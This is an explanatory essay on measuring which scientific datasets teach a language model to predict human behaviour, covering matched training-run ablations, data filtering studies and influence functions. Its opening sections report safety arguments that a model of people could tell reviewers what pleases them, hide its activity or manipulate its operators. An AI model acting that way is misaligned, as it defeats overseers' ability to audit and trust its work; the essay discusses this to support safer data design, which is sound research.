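# Finding which scientific datasets teach an AI model to predict people: matched training runs and data attribution

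## Why look for knowledge of human psychology in scientific data

An AI model gets most of its abilities from its training data, so one way to keep a model from having a particular ability is to leave out the data that teaches it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, tested this by removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a training set and training new models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while the models kept their useful abilities.

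Some AI safety researchers have proposed AI systems that are very good at science and engineering but have little ability to predict what a person will think, feel or do. To build such a system, a developer would start by removing the obvious sources from the training data, such as psychology textbooks, novels and social media posts. That may not be enough, because a model could also learn some psychology from medical papers, clinical-trial records, brain scans and genetic databases. Removing all of these would deprive the model of much of its knowledge of medicine and biology, so the developer needs to know which datasets teach it to predict people.

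### An AI that does science without modelling people

The case for such a system goes back to *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar of the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. They use "human models" to mean the parts of an AI system that predict or imitate human preferences, thinking or behaviour.

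Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking an AI's work. They imagine asking a very capable system to design the mass transit network for a new city. Its builders first try it on invented cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the system has no model of people, looking good is fairly strong evidence that a design is good. If the system does model people, it may have found a design that suits the reviewers better than it suits the passengers. The reviewers can't easily tell, because the system has learned to predict their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers, and whose score is then a poorer guide to how well the student knows the subject.

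The other relevant reason is the risk of manipulation. A system that goes wrong through an ordinary programming bug might hide its activity, break into secure computers or persuade its operators to go along with it, and a good psychological model of the operators would make each of these easier. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small deviation from the intended design could turn modelling into manipulation. They do not consider their arguments decisive, and they list several difficulties. One is that even abstract tasks "leak at least a little information" about the people who set them, as a puzzle does about its designer.

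*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it was considering nothing else. Hubinger expected such a model to be much worse at deceiving people. It might also be less likely to become an agent with its own goals, since modelling agents could push a model in that direction.

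Hubinger thought that a STEM AI might bring huge economic gains through work such as protein folding, but that it could not help make other AI systems safe, because that job requires thinking about people. As a partial remedy, Hubinger suggested using it for projects like whole-brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software. The suggestion is awkward because emulating human brains would presumably require training the system on detailed data about them.

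In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Skladany applies a more recent version of the idea to commercial chatbots, arguing that lawmakers should ban behavioural economics and neuroscience research from training data, with possible exceptions for specialised medical and educational tools. Skladany wants to protect consumers and voters from manipulation, but concedes that a model might learn the same human weaknesses from the way people communicate. The proposal selects data by subject matter and does not measure how much a model gains from those subjects, or how much it would still gain from the rest of its training data.

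### Three routes from technical data to people

Delay discounting is the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. It is a convenient example because it appears in several quite different kinds of technical data.

The most direct way scientific data can teach a model about people is by stating a finding about them. Elad, Story and colleagues (2026), in *Delay discounting correlates with depression but does not predict relapse*, offered hypothetical choices between less money sooner and more money later to 97 people who had recovered from depression and were taking antidepressants, and to 54 people with no history of it. The recovered patients were more impatient by 0.34 standard deviations, which is a small gap. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen patient would be more impatient than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 60% of the time. The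 paper also gives the standard equation for such choices, in which a reward *R* after a delay *d* is worth *R*/(1 + *Kd*) today, and *K* is the person's impatience. Someone with a *K* of 0.01 per day would value $30 in 100 days at $15 now. This equation, printed in a psychiatry journal, is a small model of a person, and a filter designed to remove psychology textbooks would probably miss it.

Records of human bodies and choices can carry similar information even when they contain no text about psychology. Clinical trials, for example, record who keeps taking their medication. *Do antidepressants change our interpretations of facial emotions?* reports that in one British trial of stopping antidepressants, the share of participants still on their trial medication fell to 86% at 12 weeks and 50% at 52 weeks. Some of those who stopped had relapsed or had changed treatment after seeing their doctor,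 so these figures reflect illness as well as choice. *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention* reports that in a trial of an online mental-health programme for workers, the people who dropped out had started with more depression, anxiety and stress than those who stayed. A model trained on that trial's tables could learn that distressed people are more likely to drop out.

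Such signals can be weak. *Statin adherence among patients with hypertension in Swedish primary health care* used routine health records to predict which patients would keep taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. If one patient kept taking the drugs and another did not, its predictions would rank the first as more likely to continue about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Genetic data can carry information about impatience. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025) linked the DNA of 134,935 people to their answers on a 27-question money questionnaire, which Elad and colleagues also used. Common genetic variants accounted for about 10% of the differences between people. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* built genetic scores from the same adult data and found that they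 were associated with delay discounting in preadolescents. These findings depend on linking DNA to questionnaire answers. DNA sequences alone would give a model far less information about impatience, so "genomic data" is too broad a category to judge as a whole.

Brain recordings have a similar limitation, because what anyone can learn from them depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Many laboratories have scanned people choosing between sooner and later rewards, using functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood flow. *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* found that the very common method of comparing scans by which option a person chose does not reliably give the expected results. Comparing them by how much the person valued the reward is more reliable.

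The last reason is that writing a scientific paper is itself human behaviour, whatever the paper's subject. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether leading AI models could identify who wrote a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named at least one author for 46% of arXiv preprints that had appeared after its training data ended, and the reviewer for 78% of peer reviews from Nature journals. Naming an author is very different from predicting what that person will feel or do, and a paper's topic narrows the list of likely authors regardless of style. Still, the results are evidence that technical writing contains information about the individuals who write it.

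### Psychology leakage as a difference between two models

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, usually the longest stage of training, the model goes through an enormous collection of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how wrong these predictions are, and it is lower when the model gave the actual next token a higher probability. The training program then computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

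Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce somewhat different models. Researchers often compare finished models on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

Psychology leakage is the ability to predict human behaviour or mental states that a model gains from data included for another purpose, such as scientific data. The word "gains" makes this a counterfactual. It compares the model that the developers have with the one that they would have had without the data. Let *D* be the whole training corpus, *S* the dataset under suspicion, and *M* the target measure, meaning the test or loss that stands for "can predict people" (choosing a good one is a problem in its own right). The removal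 effect of *S* is then

$$\Delta_M(S \mid D) = \text{average over seeds of } \big[\, M(\text{trained on } D) - M(\text{trained on } D \text{ without } S) \,\big]$$

Suppose *M* is the percentage of correct answers on some test, and models average 62 when trained with the dataset and 59 when trained without it. The removal effect is then 3 points. Averaging matters because two models trained on the same data might differ by 3 points just because their random seeds differ. When *M* is a loss, lower values are better, so a dataset that helps the model predict people has a negative removal effect.

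The vertical bar in the formula means that a dataset's removal effect depends on the rest of the corpus. Suppose a psychiatry paper and a medical textbook in the same corpus both describe the impatience of recovered patients. If only one is removed, the model still learns the fact from the other. Each therefore has a removal effect of about zero, and a developer who tested them one at a time would find no reason to remove either, although removing both would remove the knowledge.

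One dataset can also make another more informative. A genetic table with a column headed "*k*" is just numbers to a model that has never seen the symbol explained. If the training data also includes papers explaining that *k* measures impatience, the same column becomes information about people. The authorship results fit this pattern, because the traces a writer leaves in a text are of little use to a model that has seen hardly anything else by that person. Desai and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it reported knowing well, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported not knowing at all.

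Anyone planning a STEM AI needs to know what a dataset teaches a model when the novels and social media have been removed from the training corpus, and tests on ordinary models may not show this. Most large models learn from ordinary web text, which is full of descriptions of human behaviour, so a medical dataset might add nothing measurable there. In the stripped corpus, the same dataset could be one of the few remaining sources of knowledge about people. It could also be useless there, if the model needed the web text to make sense of it.

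A model may not learn everything its data contain. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) studied models pretrained on fMRI scans, several of them by filling in hidden parts of the data. They tried to predict 955 people's general cognitive scores from their scans. Plain correlations between the activity of different brain regions worked moderately well, with a correlation of 0.39 between predicted and actual scores. With the internal features of BrainLM, a pretrained model with 650 million parameters, the correlation was 0.003, effectively zero. A smaller version of BrainLM did slightly better. They argue that heartbeat, breathing and head movement dominate the scans, so a model can lower its loss by reproducing those and neglecting the fainter patterns related to cognition. Their explanation is supported by a further experiment, in which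 they trained BrainLM further with a loss aimed at the neglected patterns and its predictions became as accurate as those from the plain correlations.

A later result tempers this one. *Open-fMIND* (2026) tested a different brain model, also on 955 people from the same scanning project, and after pretraining its features predicted cognition with a correlation of 0.415. Pretrained brain models can therefore hold this kind of information. But the same network with random parameters reached 0.380, because an untrained network preserves much of the information in a scan. Pretraining added only 0.035, well under the standard deviation of about 0.095 across the test splits. The 0.415 alone would greatly overstate the training data's contribution, which is a good reason to define leakage as a difference. These are specialised models of brain scans, and a language model trained on papers about the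 same scans might behave quite differently.

Reading a dataset can show what a model might learn from it, but not what it will learn. The most direct way to find out is to train matched models with and without the dataset and compare them, which is called matched ablation. Training-data attribution takes less computation, at least in theory. It starts from a single trained model and estimates how much particular data contributed to its behaviour, often with gradient-based methods called influence functions. Sceptics doubt that either approach can work, because they think knowledge of people has no single source in the data.

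## The case for training matched models with and without a dataset

The main argument for matched ablation is that it directly measures the effect of removing a dataset, because that effect is defined as the difference between models trained with and without the dataset. Researchers do not need a theory of how a network stores what it learns. If a collection of neuroscience papers teaches a model something about people, models trained without those papers should do worse on a good test, whether the papers stated the fact outright, helped the model interpret other data, or worked in some way nobody had considered.

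The comparison also supports a causal conclusion, much as a clinical trial does. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with and without text on dual-use biology, meaning biology that could help both medicine and weapons programmes. The models had the same size and training settings and differed only in their data. In an EleutherAI blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the team argues that this lets them make causal claims about the effect of filtering out that text. Comparing two companies' finished models would not support such claims, because those models would differ in many other ways.

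Once the models are trained, researchers can also score them on any number of tests, including tests invented later. This is useful when there is no agreed way to measure an ability, as with predicting people.

### From a corpus to a comparison

Suppose a developer has removed novels, social media and psychology textbooks from its training corpus. Six life-science fields remain: molecular biology, genetics, physiology, epidemiology, neuroscience and psychiatry. The developer wants to know how much each teaches a model about people.

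The developer first has to assign documents to fields, and many will fit more than one. A paper on the genetics of depression, for example, belongs to both genetics and psychiatry. If it counts only as genetics, some psychiatry stays in the corpus when the developer removes psychiatry. If it counts as both, the two removals overlap. Either rule can work, but the developer should choose one before seeing any results.

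Classification errors also affect the result. Documents that the classifier misses stay in the corpus and make the field look less important than it is. Documents that it flags wrongly are removed along with the field, so the experiment measures the effect of removing both. O'Brien and colleagues' first filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. On labelled test documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only about half of what it flagged was relevant. Those error rates suit a developer who wants to remove dangerous material better than a researcher who wants to measure the effect of one field.

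A classifier can score well on test documents and still filter poorly. In a filtering experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier on documents they had generated with a language model. The best scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But when they added it as a second step to another classifier and trained a model on the filtered data, the model's score on harmful questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the generated ones. A researcher separating six life sciences would therefore want to check a sample of real documents by hand.

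The developer then removes one field's documents, with or without replacing them, and trains a model on the result. The paired models can start from the same random parameters. They can also train on their shared documents at the same points if the replacement documents take the removed documents' places in the training order. The developer hopes that the two models will then share most of their random variation, so that the remaining difference comes from the data.

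Giving both models the same initial parameters and data order may remove only some of the random variation between them. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five 300-million-parameter models to see where the variation between runs comes from. When both the initial parameters and the data order varied, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082. Fixing the data order reduced it only to 0.0076, and fixing the initial parameters only to 0.0072. Either source of randomness is enough to produce most of the variation, because small disturbances grow during training. Removing a dataset is also a disturbance, so even two models that share everything else may diverge. Sharing the randomness takes almost no extra effort and is worth doing, but the developer still has to repeat the comparison over several seeds and average the results.

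### What goes in the gap

If neuroscience makes up 5% of the corpus, removing it leaves a model with 5% less to read. The developer could accept the shorter training run, but then the comparison mixes the effect of losing neuroscience with the effect of losing training. Most researchers keep the total constant by adding something else. With replacement data *R*, the experiment measures

$$M(\text{trained on } D) - M(\text{trained on } D \text{ without } S \text{, plus } R)$$

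The difference between the matched models measures the value of the removed dataset relative to its replacement. If the developer replaced neuroscience papers with detective novels, the model would probably get better at predicting people, and neuroscience would appear to have a negative effect. Replacing the same papers with inorganic chemistry could make the effect positive. Both results would be correct, because each compares neuroscience with a different replacement.

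Published experiments have handled the gap in several ways. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a small part of the remaining data when training their filtered models, so that every model processed 550 billion tokens. For one of their filters, in the last stage of training, they instead replaced the missing text with documents that the list of terms had flagged but a second classifier had cleared. These were mostly harmless scientific documents, so the amount of science stayed roughly constant. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool of documents and drew filtered and unfiltered datasets with equal numbers of examples.

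The right replacement for the neuroscience papers depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. A developer who would otherwise train on more physics should use physics. A researcher who wants to know whether neuroscience is more informative about people than biology in general should use other biology. It would also help to train some models without a random sample of documents equal in size to the neuroscience collection. If those models lose as much ability as the ones without neuroscience, the loss probably had little to do with the papers' subject.

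### When one dataset covers for another

The simplest design is leave-one-out, in which each model lacks one field and has the other five. It can fail badly when two fields teach the same thing. Here is an invented example, with scores on a test of predicting people:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| All six fields | 70 |
| Without neuroscience | 69 |
| Without psychiatry | 69 |
| Without either | 62 |

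Leaving out either neuroscience or psychiatry alone lowers the model's score by 1 point. Leaving out both lowers it by 8 points, four times the 2-point loss a developer might expect after running only the first two experiments. Researchers call the effect of removing many examples together a group effect.

An add-one-in design starts with a corpus that has neither field and adds one at a time. In the example, adding either field raises the score from 62 to 69, so each seems to be worth 7 points. These effects add up to 14 points, which overstates the fields' combined effect, whereas the leave-one-out effects understate it. Add-one-in is still the better guide for someone building an AI from a stripped corpus, because it measures what a field teaches when little else in the data teaches the same thing.

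A factorial design trains a model on every combination of fields, here all four rows of the table, so it shows the overlap directly. A developer who wants one number per field can use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. It averages a field's contribution over every order in which the fields could be added. Neuroscience adds 7 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, for an average of 4. Psychiatry also gets 4, and the two shares add up to the joint gain of 8.

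Shapley shares divide credit fairly among datasets, but they are poor predictions of what happens when one is removed. No removal in the example lowers the score by 4 points. A developer deciding what to leave out should look at the scores for the corpora it could use, the most important of which is the score of 62.

This kind of overlap does occur. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a 950-million-parameter model a final round of training on different combinations of worked solutions in mathematics, science and coding. The table shows its scores on GSM8K, a test of school-level mathematics word problems, and MATH, a harder mathematics test.

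| Final training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and coding | 68.5 | 57.8 |
| Without mathematics | 65.3 | 29.4 |
| Without science | 65.6 | 58.4 |
| Without either | 31.0 | 16.2 |

Removing the mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score by 3.2 points and removing the science data lowered it by 2.9, but removing both lowered it by 37.5. Apparently, either dataset could teach the model to work through a word problem. The science data was a much weaker substitute on MATH, where removing the mathematics data alone lowered the score by 28.4 points. How redundant two datasets are therefore depends on the target measure as well as on the data. Psychiatry and neuroscience data could be interchangeable for predicting that a depressed person will be impatient, but not at all for predicting what someone will say in an argument.

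Running both simpler designs can detect the problem with little compute. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did this with eight categories of data from a late stage in the training of a 32-billion-parameter model. It measured the model's ability to detect changes to its own internal activity, scored as the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. The score was 14.4 with all eight categories, 8.3 to 14.2 with one category left out, and 3.8 to 14.9 with one category alone. The paper concludes that no single category was necessary or sufficient. But the 14.9 came from multilingual data alone, so on this measure that category looks sufficient. Leave-one-out runs by themselves would have shown only that removing it lowered the score the most.

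A full factorial design over six fields requires 64 corpora, which is a lot but conceivable. Over sixty subfields, it would require more than a billion billion. The alternative is to train models on random combinations of subfields and use regression to estimate how much each one contributed.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, applied this idea to individual training examples. They used CIFAR-10, a standard training set of 50,000 small labelled photographs. They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the photographs, and recorded how confidently each classifier identified each test image. For each test image, they then fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts this confidence by adding a constant and a fixed weight for every photograph the classifier was trained on. The weights estimate how much each photograph helps or hurts the classifier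 on that image.

The formulas predicted the results of training on new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. Predicting the effect of removing a deliberately chosen set is harder, and closer to what a developer needs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with sets of 10 to 1,280 photographs, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96. They also found that for about half of the test images, removing about 250 well-chosen photographs, or 0.5% of the training set, was enough to make classifiers mislabel the image.

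Each of those classifiers took 17 seconds to train. Language models take much longer, so no one will train 300,000 of them. But a developer interested in sixty subfields needs to estimate only sixty weights instead of 50,000, so a few hundred small models might be enough.

A linear formula cannot represent redundancy. Fitted to the four scores in the invented example, it gives each field a weight of 4, so it predicts that removing neuroscience alone would lower the score by 4 points, when the true drop is 1. A developer who suspects the overlap can fix this by adding a term for the combination of neuroscience and psychiatry. The size of the random subsets also matters. Ilyas and colleagues found a test photograph with several near-duplicates in the training set. Datamodels fitted on random tenths of the data identified the duplicates, but those fitted on random halves did not. A random half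 that lacks one duplicate usually contains another that has the same effect. Small subsets are probably closer to the situation that the developer of an AI built on a stripped corpus cares about.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose that models trained on identical data differ from one another by a standard deviation σ of 1 point on the target measure, and the developer wants to detect an effect δ of 1 point. The usual standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and to have an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting an effect that really exists. The number of runs needed in each arm, with the dataset and without it, is then roughly

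$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 16$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Testing one field takes 32 runs, 16 with its datasets and 16 without. Testing all six fields by leaving out one at a time takes 112 runs, 16 for the complete models, which every test shares, and 16 for each field left out. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect of half a point takes about 63 runs per arm.

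A standard deviation of 1 point is a reasonable guess. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three versions of a 1.6-billion-parameter model that shared the first 90% of their training and then read different samples of the same web data. On SocialIQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday social situations, they scored 54.2, 53.2 and 54.2. Models that differed from the start would probably vary more. For speech models, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) did the same power calculation with a measured standard deviation of 1.2 on one of its scores. It found that detecting a difference of 1 would take 24 runs and detecting a difference of 0.5 would take 94, which it describes as "more than anyone will train". These numbers are rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only six runs.

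Very few experiments come near these numbers. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that researchers rarely repeat pretraining comparisons over independent seeds at the scale of a few billion parameters, and that recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters used one run per method. Papers often print an error bar anyway, but it usually reflects only the limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which gave language models further training in such a language, found that the variation between repeated runs was about twice as large as that error bar. The paper acknowledges that the project had until then been "comparing interventions against zero".

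The most effective way to get by with fewer runs is to measure loss on a relevant set of texts instead of the percentage of correct answers. Loss reflects even small shifts in a model's predictions, including those that leave its preferred answer, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), three seeds for each design were enough to establish a difference of 0.015 in loss with a p-value below 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. However, a model with lower loss on text about people may not be better at predicting them.

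Researchers can also identify noisy benchmarks in advance from a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial parameters and ten that differed only in data order. The benchmarks on which these models disagreed most were largely the ones on which a single model's score also fluctuated late in training. The paper recommends averaging a model's score over its last few saved versions, which reduces this fluctuation but can't remove lasting differences between seeds.

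The factorial design measures each field's average effect more precisely than the leave-one-out experiment, and with fewer runs. With one run on each of the 64 combinations of six fields, every field is present in 32 runs and absent from the other 32. The standard error of its average effect is 0.25 points, compared with 0.35 for the 112-run leave-one-out experiment. The same 64 runs also measure the overlap between any two fields with a standard error of 0.5 points, so the 6-point overlap between neuroscience and psychiatry in the invented example would be obvious. The design is less precise about the effect of removing a field from the complete corpus, because it averages over every combination of the other fields. This matters little to a developer who plans to remove several fields anyway.

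### What matched filtering has shown

The best-documented experiment is by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, first on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material.

Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from the list, which was 8.4% of documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. Their weak filter did the same in the first stage. In the second, it sent the flagged documents to a small language model they had trained to tell dual-use biology from ordinary biology, and removed only what that model rejected, about 5%. They also tried the other two ways of combining the stages.

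The researchers used WMDP-Bio as the target measure. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. They found that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together and instead compares the probability the model assigns to each.

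| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice (%) | WMDP-Bio, options scored separately (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Both filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version of the test, but on the multiple-choice version they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Either version alone would have given too simple a picture. The filtered models may have retained some of the knowledge, or the remaining multiple-choice questions may still have had answers that could be guessed without it.

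Each condition had only one model, but the fall in the target score is too large to be luck. All four combinations of filters gave multiple-choice scores between 34.0 and 36.8, far below 43.0. The weak filter appears to have improved the general scores by almost 2 points, but one run per condition is not enough to tell whether the filter, the replacement documents or the seed was responsible. The evidence rules out serious damage to general ability, but not small changes in either direction.

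The filter had removed some exam-like text, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models scored lower because they were less familiar with the question format, rather than because they lacked biology knowledge. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap of roughly 10 points between them remained.

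The loss of knowledge also persisted when the team trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the subject that the filter had removed. The models learned some of it, but after 10,000 training steps they still did worse than the unfiltered model had done before any extra training. Extra training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back. For comparison, the team treated an unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. A little further training, even on the unrelated text, undid the circuit breaking. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and were not just failing to show it.

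The filtered models could still use the information when someone supplied it. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. EleutherAI reports that the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason about the subject. Likewise, a model that had never read any psychiatry might make good use of a psychiatry textbook it found with a search tool. A matched ablation for psychology leakage should therefore test the models with and without reference material.

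Chen and colleagues report less, but their experiment used an AI company's own models and data. Accuracy on questions testing harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is a 33% reduction when measured above the 25% that guessing gives. They give each accuracy as plus or minus 0.4. If that is a standard error covering only the choice of questions, and repeated runs vary twice as much, the drop is still more than two standard errors, so it is probably real. When they filtered aggressively, the unintended losses were mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. Mathematics results rose at some settings and fell at others, as one would expect from noise.

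Both experiments removed a subject that the researchers had chosen in advance. Zhao and colleagues at Meta came closer to searching for a source. They trained small models on seven datasets, then left out each dataset in turn and measured the loss on texts they chose to represent coding, mathematics and general knowledge. They sampled equally from every dataset, so that the largest would not dominate, and never repeated an example.

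The most important dataset for all three abilities was FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Removing it hurt coding and mathematics more than removing the specialised datasets did. The test texts for coding and mathematics did not come from FineWeb-Edu, so similarity between the training and test texts does not fully explain the result. However, the researchers selected those test texts with a classifier built for FineWeb-Edu, which may have helped it a little. FineWeb-Edu may also have mattered more because nothing else in the mixture resembled a broad sample of the web, whereas two of the seven datasets were mathematical and could partly replace each other.

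In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, removing different types of text from the training data of some. Books and varied web pages were the most useful sources for answering questions, often more useful than text from the same field as the questions. The best models were trained on all the types of text. The researchers could not predict a filter's effect from measurable characteristics of the text it removed, which is a fair argument for doing the training runs.

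### Why psychology is harder to remove than a subject

Filtering worked on dual-use biology because the subject has its own vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues built a list of terms from about 24,000 relevant papers that experts had already identified. More than 90% of the documents in their corpus contained fewer than two of those terms, so they could remove the subject and keep nearly all of the corpus. They also had a test with definite right answers.

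None of this holds for psychology, because people want things, make excuses and change their minds in almost every kind of text, usually without any technical term that a filter could detect. A filter could easily find papers on delay discounting, but it would have much more trouble with a surgeon's case report that mentions in passing that the patient had put off the operation for two years out of fear. A model might also learn about people from indirect evidence that no filter for psychological content would recognise.

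O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis about when filtering works, which their experiment did not test. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were not reliably safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can keep a model from acquiring *knowledge*, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not *propensities* such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anything. If they are right, predicting people falls partly into each category. The equation for delay discounting is knowledge in their sense. Guessing how a colleague will take bad news is closer to a general skill, and Zhao and colleagues' results show how much a general skill can depend on broad, miscellaneous text.

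It therefore makes sense for a developer with six life-science fields to start by removing all six at once from the stripped corpus. A joint effect of 8 points, as in the invented example, would show up with two or three runs per arm, and would justify running the factorial design to find out which fields are responsible. If removing all six makes no detectable difference, either the fields teach the model little about people or the rest of the stripped corpus teaches it the same things. The developer could then keep all six, and would have to look for the source of any remaining ability in the physics, the chemistry and the code.

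## The case for tracing predictions back with influence functions

Suppose the developer removes all six life-science fields and the model still predicts people as well as before. The ability could come from anywhere in the rest of the corpus, and testing each new guess takes another set of training runs. Training-data attribution doesn't require a guess, because it scores every document in the corpus for its contribution to a chosen behaviour. It scores the surgeon's case report about the frightened patient just as it scores a psychiatry textbook, even though nobody had reason to suspect the report.

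The developer can also decide how to group the papers after scoring them. The developer can add up the same scores by field, then by journal, then by whether the paper describes individual patients, without training another model.

Further questions about the same model need no new training either. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored all 365 million passages in an 8-billion-parameter model's training data against more than 5,000 factual questions. Measuring each passage's effect by leaving it out and retraining would have taken at least 365 million training runs.

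The scores are estimates, and for many methods they agree only loosely with the results of retraining. But the developer can use even rough scores to choose a short list of candidates to test with matched ablations.

### From extra weight to a score

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took a technique that statisticians had long used on simpler models and applied it to neural networks. Let the training examples be $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example *z* when the model has parameters *θ*. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss as low as possible:

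$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Deleting *z* and training again would give its exact effect, but slowly. Koh and Liang instead give *z* a small extra weight *ε* and work out how far the lowest point moves. The new lowest point $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. The gradient at a lowest point is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

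When *ε* is small, the new lowest point is only a short distance Δ from the old one. The gradient of *R* was zero at the old point, and over that distance it changes by about *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Ignoring terms of order *ε*² leaves

$$H\Delta + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

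A developer cares about what the model does, and not about its parameters as such. Let *f* be any smooth measure of the model's behaviour. By the chain rule, *f* changes at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = \frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Each example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so removing it means setting *ε* to −1/*n*. The value of *f* with the example minus its value without it is therefore about $\mathcal{I}_f(z)/n$, which estimates the removal effect of a single document.

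For language models, *f* is usually the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to some text *q*, called the query. Its gradient is the gradient of the loss on *q* with the sign reversed, so the two minus signs cancel:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = \nabla L(q, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. A positive score means that training on *z* makes the query text more likely. Papers differ on the sign, however. Koh and Liang measured the effect on the loss, so a positive score in their work means the example is harmful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reversed the sign, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Anyone comparing published scores has to check each paper's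 sign convention.

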